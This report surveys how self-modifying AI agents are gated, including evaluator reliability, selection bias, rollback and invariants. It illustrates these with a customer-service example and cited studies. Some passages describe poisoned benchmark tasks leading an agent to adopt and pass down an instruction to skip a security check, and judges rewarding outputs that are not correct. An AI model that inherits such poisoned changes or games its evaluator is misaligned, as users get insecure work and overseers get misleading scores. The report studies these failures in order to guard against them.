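# Verifying the performance gains of self-modifying AI agents: acceptance tests, evaluator revision, rollback and invariants

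## How an agent changes itself and decides what to keep

A self-modifying agent is software that carries out tasks and also changes its own instructions, tools, code or parameters to do later tasks better. In current systems, the core is usually a large language model, a neural network that reads text and writes replies. A harness surrounds the model. It consists of the prompts that instruct the model, the tools it can call, the memory it can read, and the code that turns its output into actions such as running a command or issuing a refund. Some agents change only the harness, while others also retrain the model. In both cases, a person or procedure has to tell good changes from bad ones, because the changes the agent keeps affect its later work.

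### One cycle of self-modification

The incumbent is the version of the agent now in use. As it works through tasks, it leaves a record of what it did and where it failed. The agent, or a second program working on its behalf, reads this record and proposes a change. The candidate is the incumbent with that change applied. An evaluator, such as a test suite, a public benchmark, or another language model acting as judge, scores the candidate. A procedure called the gate then uses the evaluator's results to accept or reject the candidate. An accepted candidate replaces the incumbent, and the next cycle starts from whichever version is in use.

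Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built MOSS, a system that runs this cycle on OpenClaw, an agent framework that people use through channels such as Slack and Discord. MOSS scans recent conversations for places where the agent did badly, and users can also flag bad replies. A separate coding agent diagnoses a batch of these failures, plans a fix and edits the source code, with one review after the plan and another after the edit. MOSS then starts temporary copies of the rewritten agent, gives them the prompts that produced the failures, and grades the replies. If the grades are good enough, MOSS asks the user for permission to swap in the new version, and it restores the old one if the new one fails a health check. On four tasks, the mean grade rose from 0.25 to 0.61 in a single cycle. But MOSS grades the new version on the failures it was trying to fix, so such a rise is weak evidence that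 the new version still handles the requests that the old one handled well.

Several of the same researchers address that gap formally in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They write the agent at step k as a pair Aₖ = (M, Cₖ), where M is a fixed language model and Cₖ is the harness. A proposed modification c yields the candidate Aₖ ⊕ c. If the gate validates c, then Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ ⊕ c; otherwise Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ. They define J(A) as the expected reward of agent A over all the tasks that users bring, and call an adoption reliable only when J(Aₖ ⊕ c) > J(Aₖ). No gate can measure J directly, so it has to estimate whether the candidate is better from scores on a sample of tasks. A false acceptance occurs when the gate adopts a candidate whose J is no higher than the current agent's.

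A system also makes choices outside the gate. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the cycle into seven operations: select a version to modify, run it, analyse the run, write the change, check that the change works at all, decide on admission, and record the outcome. The choice of which version to modify matters in systems that keep many versions at once, and recording matters in all systems. The system described in *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) saves the new code with its settings, documentation and full evaluation results when it adopts a change, so that the next round of analysis refers to the version that is actually running.

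### Sixty against sixty-four

To illustrate the gate's problem, suppose a company tests its customer-service agent on 100 tasks, and the incumbent solves 60. The agent then rewrites part of its harness, and the candidate solves 64. Task by task, the two versions compare as follows.

| | Candidate solves | Candidate fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent solves | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| Incumbent fails | 12 | 28 | 40 |
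| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The rewrite fixed 12 failures and broke 8 earlier successes. A greedy gate, which accepts any candidate whose measured score exceeds the incumbent's, adopts it without looking at the 8. The theory by Cai and colleagues separates the same two quantities: the change in expected reward equals the contribution from tasks where the incumbent fails plus the contribution from tasks where it succeeds. Here that is 12/100 − 8/100 = 4/100, at least on these 100 tasks. (Their version uses probabilities, since an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.)

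Wang and colleagues tested four published methods of harness evolution on two harnesses and two benchmarks, sixteen combinations in all. They ran the original agent and the final one eight times each on every task. In every combination, the final agent solved some tasks that the original never solved, but failed all eight attempts at others that the original had solved at least once. In one combination, on a 97-task banking benchmark, the average success rate rose by 5.2 percentage points. The number of tasks solved at least once rose from 53 to 56, with thirteen tasks gained and ten lost.

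Some gates also check whether a change damages something that used to work. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let an agent write new behavioural rules for itself after a failure, and an external program decides whether to keep each rule. When possible, the program replays up to three failed sessions and up to two sessions that contain earlier successes. It keeps the rule only if the target score rises by at least 0.05 on one of the failures and no measured score on any replayed session falls by 0.05 or more. Replay led to the rejection of 383 proposed rules, of which 211 had improved the failure that prompted them but damaged something that used to work. A gate that checked only for the repair would have accepted all 211. Replaying at most two sessions with earlier successes gives limited protection, though, and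 the researchers acknowledge that the gate can miss side effects outside the sampled cases.

### What an agent can change

The smallest change the customer-service agent can make is to a prompt. It might add an instruction to look up the order before offering a refund. The agent could also rewrite the definition of its refund tool to require an order number. It could change its memory by storing notes on past cases or altering the rule for which notes it retrieves.

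Deeper changes reach the harness code, which decides where a message goes and what runs next. The MOSS paper argues for changes at this level because rewording a prompt cannot fix code that sends a message to the wrong place or corrupts a session's state. The paper adds that a code edit takes effect every time, whereas a new instruction works only as far as the model reads and follows it. Changes to the harness can also cause a wider range of damage, which is one reason MOSS runs the whole agent before swapping in the new version, rather than relying on code review alone.

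An agent can also change its model's weights, the numerical parameters of the network. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field by whether the weights or the harness changes. According to the paper, changes to the weights consolidate gains slowly but stably, while changes to the harness are typically faster and easier to reverse. Many recent experiments do not change the weights, partly because training is expensive and because many of the strongest models are available only as a remote service.

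Finally, an agent can change the procedure that produces its changes. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, give the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. It might adopt a standing instruction to run tests, which changes how it does its tasks. It might revise the rule that selects examples for its own training, which changes how later versions learn. Or it might revise how it comes up with such rules, for instance by searching over several candidates instead of adjusting a single rule. Pu and colleagues reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that, as in the third case, revise and reuse their method of revision.

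Designers usually keep some parts out of the agent's reach. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) lists prompts, skills, tool interfaces and two internal policies as the only editable surfaces, which excludes the evaluator, the checks for contaminated data and the training code. Each candidate changes only one surface, so it is easier to trace a change in the score to an edit. This matters because Wang and colleagues found that edits that help individually can lose or change their value in combination. Tayebati and colleagues prevent the agent from editing the evaluator, the gate, the replayed cases or the record of past decisions. They state that this protection assumes the agent is not trying to get around it.

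### Why a persistent change differs from a retry

In this report, an agent modifies itself when it makes a change that lasts beyond the current task. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, count an update as self-evolution only if it has a lasting effect on the agent's behaviour. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes adaptation during a task from adaptation that carries over to later tasks. An agent that fails a task, reads the error message and tries again has adapted without modifying itself. A reminder to run the tests before submitting one patch is also a temporary adjustment, but it becomes a modification if the agent adds it to the prompt that begins every later task.

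A persistent change needs more evidence than a retry. A failed retry usually harms only the current task, but a persistent change affects every later task, including those that the incumbent handled well, and it shapes the experience from which the agent draws its next proposals. A successful retry is also weak evidence for making the fix permanent, because it covers one case and the permanent version will affect thousands.

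*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) expands the distinction into levels of claims, each requiring more evidence than the one below. At L0, a system adapts within a task, but only until it resets. L1 requires a gain that persists in later, independent attempts. At L2, the system has changed its own improvement process, and later updates follow the changed process. L3 requires a controlled demonstration that the new process learns better than the old one. The customer-service agent has reached L1 if its four extra points are genuine.

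The boundary is less clear in a running service than these definitions suggest, because a rule has to be in force before anyone can measure its effects. Tayebati and colleagues therefore give a new rule provisional authority during its trial and lasting authority only after it passes.

### From proofs to benchmarks

Programs that revise themselves are older than language models. Ren and colleagues trace them back through EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program of the early 1980s, which rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on a human user who interpreted the output and removed the bad rules. In the 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber and co-workers automated part of that job with the success-story algorithm, which undoes earlier self-modifications that have not led to a lasting increase in the rate of reward.

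*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that rewrites its own code only after it has proved that the rewrite yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The design remains theoretical.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the requirement to prove that a change will help. They argued that such proofs are impossible for realistic systems, since a new testing tool, for example, may help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another. Their system instead tests each change on coding benchmarks. It starts with a single coding agent, made of a frozen language model and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 iterations, it picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. The parent studies its own benchmark logs, proposes a feature and writes it into its own code. The resulting child enters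 the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, whether or not it beats its parent. High-scoring versions with few working children are the most likely to be picked as parents, but any archived version can be.

Testing is expensive, so the system tests each child in stages. On SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks in Python repositories, each child first attempts 10 tasks, and one that can still edit code attempts 50 more. Only a child that solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks in the archive's top two goes on to 200 tasks. Over the run, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The 16.5-point gain on the full benchmark was about a third smaller than the 24-point gain on the search tasks.

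The archive seems to have helped. A variant that always modified its latest working version did worse, as did one in which the agent that wrote the changes never improved. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A gate that rejected any child scoring below its parent would have discarded both. There is also some evidence that the improvements weren't specific to one test, since the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's 14.2%.

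An archive suits a search inside a sandbox, where a weak version harms nobody. But one version of the customer-service agent has to answer customers on any given day, so the choice between 60 and 64 has to be made before later descendants exist.

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the rules for its archive or the way it chose parents. Its design also assumes that an agent which gets better at coding gets better at modifying itself, which is plausible when the tasks are coding tasks but doubtful for other tasks. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the agent that does the tasks and the agent that modifies it into one editable program. When the task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper, the median test score across five runs rose from 0.0 to 0.710, but stayed at 0.0 when the modifying agent could not change. The starting score exaggerates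 the gain, because the first agent scored zero only for failing to give its answers in the required format. Evaluation and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents again stayed fixed, and the researchers do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

### Four questions about every accepted change

The candidate's score of 64 may overstate its real gain, either through luck or because the rewrite fits these 100 tasks and few others. One way to check is to test the candidate on held-out tasks, which played no part in producing or selecting it.

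The evaluator will eventually need to change, because the company will find a test with a wrong answer or start selling a product that the tests do not cover. Once it revises the tests, a new score of 64 and an old score of 60 no longer measure the same thing. To compare the old and new evaluators, the company scores both against an anchor, which is a fixed set of cases with trusted answers.

To undo a bad change, the company can roll the agent back to an earlier version or state. But *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) warns that rollback covers only the effects within its recovery model. For example, restoring last week's prompt does not recover a refund the agent has already paid. The company therefore needs recovery semantics, an exact statement of what counts as restoring the earlier state.

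An invariant is a property that holds in the first version of an agent and that every accepted change must preserve. Pu and colleagues recount an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which tampered benchmark tasks led a hyperagent to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. A rule that every version must keep that check would be an invariant. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) argues that the components such controls govern must not be able to override them, so the agent cannot decide whether the rule still applies.

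## Why a higher score may not mean a better agent

The rewritten customer-service agent solved 64 of the 100 test tasks, and the incumbent solved 60. That difference could mislead the company in four ways. The 4-point gain could be luck, especially if the company picked the best of several candidates. The rewrite could have made the agent worse at requests that the test barely covers. The evaluator could be wrong about which tasks the agent solved. And a version that scores well today could still be a poor starting point for later versions. More test data fixes the first problem if the tasks are new, and it helps with the second if they include the requests the agent now handles worse. It does not correct an evaluator's systematic errors, and it cannot show how later versions will perform unless someone builds and tests them.

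### Chance and selection

The two versions gave the same result on 80 of the 100 tasks, so the evidence about which is better comes from the other 20, where the candidate won 12 and lost 8. If the versions were equally good, each of those 20 outcomes would be as likely to go one way as the other. The probability of at least 12 wins would then be the same as that of at least 12 heads in 20 coin tosses:

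P(X ≥ 12) = Σₖ₌₁₂²⁰ C(20, k) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.25

An equally good candidate therefore does at least this well one time in four. A greedy gate also accepts 11 wins against 9 losses, so it would adopt an equally good candidate with probability 0.41.

Most systems try more than one candidate. Suppose the agent writes ten, all as good as the incumbent and each differing from it on 20 tasks. If the ten comparisons are independent, the probability that at least one shows a gain of 4 points or more is 1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94. In practice the candidates share an incumbent and a set of tasks, which usually lowers this probability, but it stays well above the 0.25 for a single candidate unless the ten are almost identical.

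*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) models a whole run in which a greedy gate scores the initial agent and then N candidates, all equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The gate accepts each candidate that scores higher than all the agents before it. Counting the initial agent as the first, the i-th score is the highest so far with probability 1/i, so the expected number of acceptances is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1). That is 2.9 for 25 candidates and 4.2 for 99. If the errors are normally distributed, the reported score rises on average by σ times the expected maximum of N + 1 standard normal variables, which is 2.51σ for 99 candidates. The expected rise on an independent audit is zero because the candidates are no better than the initial agent.

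In the example, 20 outcomes changed, so the difference in score between two equally good versions has a standard deviation of √20 ≈ 4.5 points, and each score has an error of σ ≈ 4.5/√2 ≈ 3.2 points. Ten candidates with no real improvement would raise the reported score by about 5 points on average, and 99 would raise it by about 8. The log of such a run would show a handful of accepted changes, each scoring higher than the last, which would look like steady progress.

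Real runs depart from this model. Errors on shared tasks are correlated, and a gate that requires a minimum margin accepts fewer false records. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as a reference point, not a bound. They also recommend a null control, in which researchers run the same loop with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help. Any gain in this control estimates the spurious part of the real loop's gain. They cite live experiments by Sun and colleagues in which up to 20.7% of promotions under existing evaluation frameworks were false.

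A larger test reduces the error. If 1,000 tasks gave the same proportions, with 120 wins and 80 losses, an equally good candidate would have a probability of only about 0.003 of doing at least this well. But the extra tasks have to be new. If the company runs each version ten times on the same 100 tasks, it averages out the luck of individual runs but still has only one sample of what customers ask. If that sample happens to include too many late parcels, a candidate that is good with late parcels will look better than it is.

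Reusing the tasks adds to this bias. Each time the gate uses them, it favours candidates whose strengths match the sample, and the next candidates start from the winner. The agent may also read its failures on the same tasks before it writes the next change. After many rounds, the score partly reflects how closely the agent fits those 100 tasks, and it tends to overstate performance on new ones. Held-out tasks lose their value in the same way once a gate has used them to choose between candidates. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results fit this pattern, since it gained less on the full Polyglot benchmark than on the tasks that guided its search.

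Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, tried to measure selection bias separately. They used 30 airline tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, to choose among eight candidate prompts, and another 20 to test the chosen prompt. It scored 0.20 lower on the test tasks than on the selection tasks. They attributed 0.09 of the gap to a difference between the two sets of tasks that affected every candidate, and 0.11 to choosing a prompt that had scored well partly by luck. Neither part was statistically significant (p = 0.17 and 0.13), and the gap did not appear in the benchmark's retail tasks. They estimate that confirming the airline result would take about 60 test tasks, so it is weak evidence of selection bias, although the bias is expected from the arithmetic alone.

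Published studies often fail to rule out that an agent's score rose without the agent improving. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. In 60% of them, the result was tested on tasks that had played no part in any selection. Human readers checked a random sample that included 22 of the 90 studies, and among those 22 the share was 45%. Only 22% of the 90 studies audited two or more runs of the full self-improvement loop, so in most of them readers cannot tell a reliable method from one lucky run.

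### Losses outside the repaired failure

A real gain of 4 points can still come with losses elsewhere. In the September 2026 study by Tayebati and colleagues, agents proposed 2,306 rules across 16 runs, and the gate kept 1,244. Of the rules rejected on the basis of replayed sessions, 211 (55%) fixed one failure but damaged something else, and the other 172 did not fix even the original failure. In one case the task-completion score fell by 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1.

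The true frequency of such damage could be higher, because the gate replays earlier successes without selecting those relevant to the rule and so can miss losses. It could also be lower. Agents behave differently from run to run, and the researchers did not repeat the replays to check the verdicts, so some of the 211 may be due to chance.

An agent's advantage can also disappear as it accumulates approved rules. Tayebati and colleagues compared an agent that accumulated rules with the unmodified agent, task by task, in each quarter of a run. With the model GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, the advantage from the rules fell from +0.017 in the first quarter to −0.016 in the last, while the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. Each rule had passed the gate individually. Together, the rules may have given conflicting guidance or competed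 for the model's attention, since its input per turn grew from 1.5 to 2.5 times that of the unmodified agent. It is unclear from the data which explanation is correct.

This clear decline occurred in only one of the five configurations with quarter-by-quarter records, and three trended upward. The p-value for the decline was 0.022, which a standard correction for five comparisons would raise to about 0.11. So the decline is not strong evidence that rules generally do harm as they accumulate.

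The system's second guard, which replays stored cases under all the current rules together, could not have detected this decline. It replays only sessions stored after a failure, and it reacts only when a single case drops by at least 0.05. Here a smaller average loss was spread over many tasks. If an overcrowded context caused the decline, a replay might not even reproduce it.

The agent with the harness scored higher than the unmodified agent in all 16 comparisons, but the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in only two. The researchers did not test an agent that kept every rule it wrote under otherwise identical conditions, so the study does not show how much of the benefit came from the gate.

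In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) used the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine to test whether a change written after an agent reads the log of a failed task addresses that failure. For many of its modifications, the system had drawn one task at random from those the parent failed and based the change on that failure. The child should solve the drawn task more often than the parent's other failed tasks if the feedback directs the change, and at the same rate if the feedback makes no difference.

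In the 145 modifications that allowed this comparison, the child solved the drawn task 12 times, against 16.4 expected by chance. The repair rate was 8.3% for the drawn tasks and 11.6% for the parents' other failures, a difference of −3.3 percentage points (95% interval −8.2 to +2.0). The test had a 0.89 probability of detecting an 8-point advantage, so it would probably have found a large effect. In the main run on SWE-bench, a typical change repaired about 7 tasks and broke about 6 out of 58.

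The best score on SWE-bench still climbed from 20% to 50%. Rong He simulated the search with changes whose true effects averaged zero but varied with a standard deviation of about 6 points. The simulation used the system's own rules for choosing parents, and its runs reached a median best score of 51%. Selection among undirected changes is therefore enough to produce the climb, although the simulation does not rule out other explanations. Some of the simulated changes do help, so the gain is not purely a product of noisy scores. But the success of the changes that survived selection is weak evidence that the next change will help.

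A useful change can also be no more likely to fix the failure that prompted it than to fix other failures. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that diagnoses a failure is instructed to propose a general improvement, and the agent that implements the proposal never sees the failure. Early in one run, three different failures led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. If many failures share a cause, a good fix repairs them all at similar rates.

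Rong He also ran controlled experiments in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, revised its own written instructions after seeing one failed question and its correct answer. Here the feedback did direct the revision, as the revised agent solved the question it had seen 51.9% of the time and the other failed questions 27.4% of the time. Yet its score on all 180 questions fell by 19 points on average, because a typical revision repaired about 10 failures and broke about 44 correct answers. More than half of the broken answers failed because of their form, often because the model had rewritten the line in its instructions that kept answers short and in the required format.

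Revisions did better, raising the score by 5.4 points, when the starting instructions contained deliberately planted errors, which gave many failures a shared cause. In a second study, where the model could not edit the format instructions, Qwen3-4B's revisions of sound instructions lowered its accuracy on held-out questions by an average of 0.2 to 1.0 points, depending on the condition. The two studies differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that much of the earlier damage came from edits to the format instructions, which had nothing to do with the failed question.

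Rong He asks researchers to keep three records for every revision: whether it repaired the failure that prompted it, the share of the parent's other failures it repaired, and the correct answers it lost. Suppose a single failed refund prompted the customer-service agent's rewrite, and the rewrite fixed it. The records would then include the repaired refund, repairs to 11 of the other 39 failures (28%), and the loss of 8 of the parent's 60 successes (13%), details that the score of 64 leaves out.

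The share of successes that a change breaks matters more as an agent improves, because the agent has fewer failures left to repair and more successes to lose. If a change repairs 30% of failures and breaks 13% of successes, an agent that solves 60 of 100 tasks gains 12 and loses about 8, a net gain of about 4 points. At the same rates, an agent that solves 80 would gain 6 and lose about 10.

More tests reveal such losses only if they include the requests that the change damages. If one request in a hundred concerns a gift card, a random sample of 100 tasks has a 37% chance of containing none, in which case the test would miss a candidate that fails every gift-card request. A sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include some, but about ten failures in 1,000 would barely lower the average, so the company would also need to check gift-card requests separately. To find rules that do harm only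 in combination, it would have to test the version containing all the accumulated rules, since testing each rule alone would not expose the problem.

### When the evaluator is wrong

The calculations so far have assumed that the evaluator knows which tasks the agent solved. Wang and Qi study when a platform can let agents change themselves without human approval, and one of their two conditions is that someone has measured how reliable the evaluator is. (The other is that the platform has kept the old version, since only a saved copy restored the original behaviour in their rollback experiment.) They define the strength of an evaluator, which they call a verifier, as the Matthews correlation between its verdicts and those of a trusted reference on the same recorded runs. Let a be the number of runs that both pass, d the number that both fail, b the number that only the evaluator passes, and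 c the number that only the reference passes. Then

strength = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c))

Strength is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. An evaluator that always gives the same verdict counts as 0, but it can still have high accuracy. If an agent succeeds in 90% of its runs, an evaluator that passes every run is right 90% of the time, even though its verdicts give no information about which runs succeeded.

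Wang and Qi tested a language-model judge on 80 runs of the airline tasks, four attempts at each of 20 tasks. They compared its judgments with those of a program that mainly checked whether the agent had left the database in the correct state.

| | Reference: success | Reference: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Judge fails | 8 | 38 | 46 |
| Total | 38 | 42 | 80 |

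The judge's strength is (30 × 38 − 4 × 8) / √(34 × 38 × 42 × 46) ≈ 0.70. This estimate is very uncertain because the errors repeat across attempts at the same task. All four false passes came from one task, and all eight false rejections came from two. Allowing for this repetition, the 95% interval runs from 0.36 to 1.00.

A second evaluator, which compared the agent's actions with a reference list, had almost the same strength, 0.67, but made the opposite mistakes. It passed 21% of the failed runs, while the language-model judge passed 10%. With 20 tasks this difference is not statistically significant, but it illustrates why a single number may not be enough. Wang and Qi recommend a separate limit on false passes where bad changes would do serious harm. To show that its false-pass rate is at most 5%, an evaluator would have to reject about 59 different failed tasks without a mistake.

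An evaluator can also stop working without any visible sign. Wang and Qi's platform uses a language-model judge to score each proposed training set from 0 to 1 before retraining a model. The judge is instructed to reward sets that draw on many different tasks and penalise sets dominated by a few. Wang and Qi gave it training sets with four levels of imbalance and held everything else fixed. In the setting the platform was using, the judge returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, whether the most common task supplied a third of the examples or more than four-fifths.

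Wang and Qi tested 37 configurations, and 9 produced the same score at all four levels. They call this silent gate collapse because the gate keeps returning plausible scores and reports no error. All nine used the smallest of three judge models. That model ran 33 of the 37 configurations, so the count alone does not show that it was the cause, but both larger models' scores changed with the imbalance on identical inputs. Collapse also depended on the data. In one series of tests, the small judge's scores did not change with imbalance in sets built from three tasks, but did in sets built from six. This judge graded training data rather than an agent's work, so 9 in 37 should not be read as an estimate of how often judges fail in general.

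Wang and Qi's delete-the-signal test detected this fault in 40 calls. The tester copies a real input, removes every trace of the property that the judge should assess, and has the judge score both versions the same number of times. If the scores match, the property isn't affecting them. Wang and Qi advise repeating the test whenever the model, the prompt or the request format changes. They fixed the fault in this case by replacing the general instruction with a maximum score of 0.10 for inputs where one task supplied more than half the examples. The judge stayed within that limit in 30 of 30 runs, but had never scored those inputs that low under the original wording.

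A weaker evaluator should lead to worse choices, but Wang and Qi could not confirm this. They created evaluators of known strength by randomly reversing a growing share of the reference's verdicts, and had each one choose among the eight airline prompts. At a strength close to 0, the chosen prompt's success rate on the test tasks was 0.067 lower than that of the prompt a perfect evaluator would choose. The trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), and the retail tasks showed no trend. The candidates were too similar to give a clear result. The prompt a perfect evaluator would choose was only 0.069 better than the average, so even a random choice would lower the success rate only slightly. Wang and Qi estimate that the experiment needed about 220 test tasks instead of 20. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that weak evaluators are safe to use.

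Whether more test data can make up for an evaluator's mistakes depends on whether those mistakes affect both versions equally. Suppose a judge wrongly passes a fraction α of failed runs and wrongly rejects a fraction φ of successful ones. If the agent's true success rate is p, the judge reports a pass rate of

α + p(1 − α − φ)

With the language-model judge's error rates of 0.10 and 0.21, a real gain of 4 points appears as a gain of about 2.8. The better version still scores higher on average, and a larger test can detect the smaller difference.

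But a rewrite can change the error rates. It might make the agent's replies sound more confident, so the judge passes more failures. If the incumbent and the candidate both fail 40 of 100 tasks, and the rewrite raises α from 0.10 to 0.20, the score rises by 4 points even though the agent solves no more tasks. Testing on 10,000 tasks would measure this false gain more precisely but would not remove it.

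Auditing an agent on new tasks does not remove the first judge's bias if a similar judge grades them. Chen and colleagues show that the expected gain on such an audit differs from the true gain by λ times the change in the first judge's bias, where λ measures how far the audit shares that bias. λ is 0 if the audit's errors are unrelated to the first judge's, and 1 if the same judge grades again in the same way. Even a judge from another model family may share the bias. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Zhou in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while the share of exactly correct answers stayed the same. In the same study, judges from other families accepted the same wrong answers. Pu and colleagues cite work by Song and colleagues in which acceptance scores rose while correctness on an external measure fell.

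To detect this kind of error, the company needs a reference whose mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, such as a program that checks whether the refund reached the right account, or a fixed set of cases with trusted labels. Changes to the benchmark can also change scores, even when every verdict is correct.

### Good scores now and good descendants later

Even a perfect evaluator with unlimited tasks measures only how well the tested version performs. In a self-modifying system, it also matters how good the later versions descended from it are. Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine on the assumption that versions that perform better also produce better descendants.

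In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found a mismatch between an agent's coding score and its metaproductivity, meaning its potential for further self-improvement. They measure this potential through the agent's clade, a biology term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine combines the descendants' benchmark scores and uses the result to guide its search. In the customer-service example, the version that solves 60 tasks might have simple code that is easy to extend, while the version that solves 64 might rely on special cases that make later changes harder. A greedy gate would keep the second version even if descendants of the first could solve 70.

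According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang, Piękos and colleagues also prove that, under reasonable assumptions, access to the true value of their measure is enough to simulate Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine. A real system has to estimate that value from the limited number of descendants it has built and tested. The descendants' scores are as subject to luck and evaluator error as any others, and a company that has to choose a version today may not have time to make the estimate.

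In the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs, Rong He also found no sign that changes to higher-scoring parents produced larger gains, which casts doubt on a simple link between scores and later progress. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced a working agent when each agent edited itself, against 33% when the initial agent made every edit. The rate for the initial agent fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second, while the rate for self-editing rose from 43% to 55%. Self-editing may therefore have helped the search by supplying more working candidates. The average change in score was also higher under self-editing, at +1.1 points against −0.7, but individual changes varied by about 7 points in both runs, so this difference could be due to chance.

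A stronger claim is that the improver, the part of the system that proposes changes, has itself become better. Rising scores do not establish this, because both the improver and the agent it works on change during a run. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two agents that both score zero. Any improver raises the first agent's score by 0.1 on average and the second's by 0.8, perhaps because the second is one bug away from working. If an early improver works on the first agent and a later improver works on the second, the later one appears better by 0.7 although the two are equally good. Conversely, a better improver may produce smaller gains than its predecessor if its agent is already near the top of the benchmark and has little left to gain.

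Let g(s, I) be the expected gain on an independent audit when improver I works on agent s with a fixed budget. The claim that a later improver I′ is better than an earlier improver I means that g(s, I′) > g(s, I) for the same agent s. If each state of the agent comes with its own improver, ordinary runs never apply two improvers to the same agent, so more data from such runs cannot provide this comparison.

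Researchers can get the missing observations from a same-start comparison. They give the earlier and later improvers identical copies of one agent and the same budget, then test the resulting agents on tasks that neither improver has used. The company could let the improvers from the 60-task and 64-task versions each make ten attempts to improve the original customer-service agent. Chen and colleagues describe such an experiment on a system called MetaRSI. The updated improver produced a gain of 7.2 points, and the original produced a gain of 4.9.

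Few studies compare earlier and later improvers under equal conditions. Of the 90 studies that Chen and colleagues examined, 26 claimed a better improver, and 23 of those reported some related comparison. Only 4 compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points at a matched budget. The later improver did better in three of them, and the result was mixed in the fourth. Another 7 studies compared a full run in which the improver could change with one in which it stayed fixed. This tests whether letting the improver change helps, but the two runs soon reach different agents, so it does not show that a later improver would beat an earlier one on the same agent.

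In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues study a system that can edit its own improver. They observed that it wrote code to track its own performance and store lessons for later generations, and concluded that it was improving its ability to improve. Such code could plausibly make the improver better, but its presence does not show how much it helps. Zhang and colleagues also transferred an evolved system to new tasks. Chen and colleagues do not count that experiment as a same-start comparison because the agent that performs the tasks was transferred together with the agent that modifies it, so an advantage on the new tasks could have come from either.

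A matched budget also leaves out the resources used to develop the later improver. Pu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting total costs separately from the comparison. With ten attempts each, the 64-task version's improver might gain 2 points more than the original improver. But if it took a thousand attempts to develop, the company might have done better to give those attempts to the original.

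## What can be proved about a change before it is adopted

After testing a candidate on 100 tasks, the company still has to estimate how it will handle other requests. A proof could cover every request, and even the behaviour of versions that nobody has built yet. But a proof starts from axioms, so someone first has to write down how the agent's computer works, how customers behave and what counts as success. If those statements are false, a valid proof can still support a bad change.

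### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes its own code only when it has a proof that the change is worthwhile. Its initial program has two parts. One deals with the environment and can be any existing learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs about the whole program, including the search itself. At each step t, the goal is to maximise the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life:

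u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here s is the machine's internal state, which includes its program, Env is the state of the environment, r is the reward at each step, and T is the last step.

The proofs start from six groups of axioms. They describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's state, which rewards and costs follow from its inputs and actions, how the environment may respond, the rules of arithmetic and probability, the machine's initial state, and the utility function u. The initial state can include the program itself without circularity because a program can contain the instructions for printing its own text. For the customer-service agent, the axioms about the environment would be the hardest to write, because they would have to describe accurately and usefully how customers write and what satisfies them.

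The proof searcher runs many short programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques, that each try to build a proof line by line. A technique can add a line only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording part of the machine's current state. Recording the state lets the machine run code and use the result, which is sometimes faster than deducing what the code would do. Because these are the only ways to add a line, the machine does not need to verify the finished proof separately.

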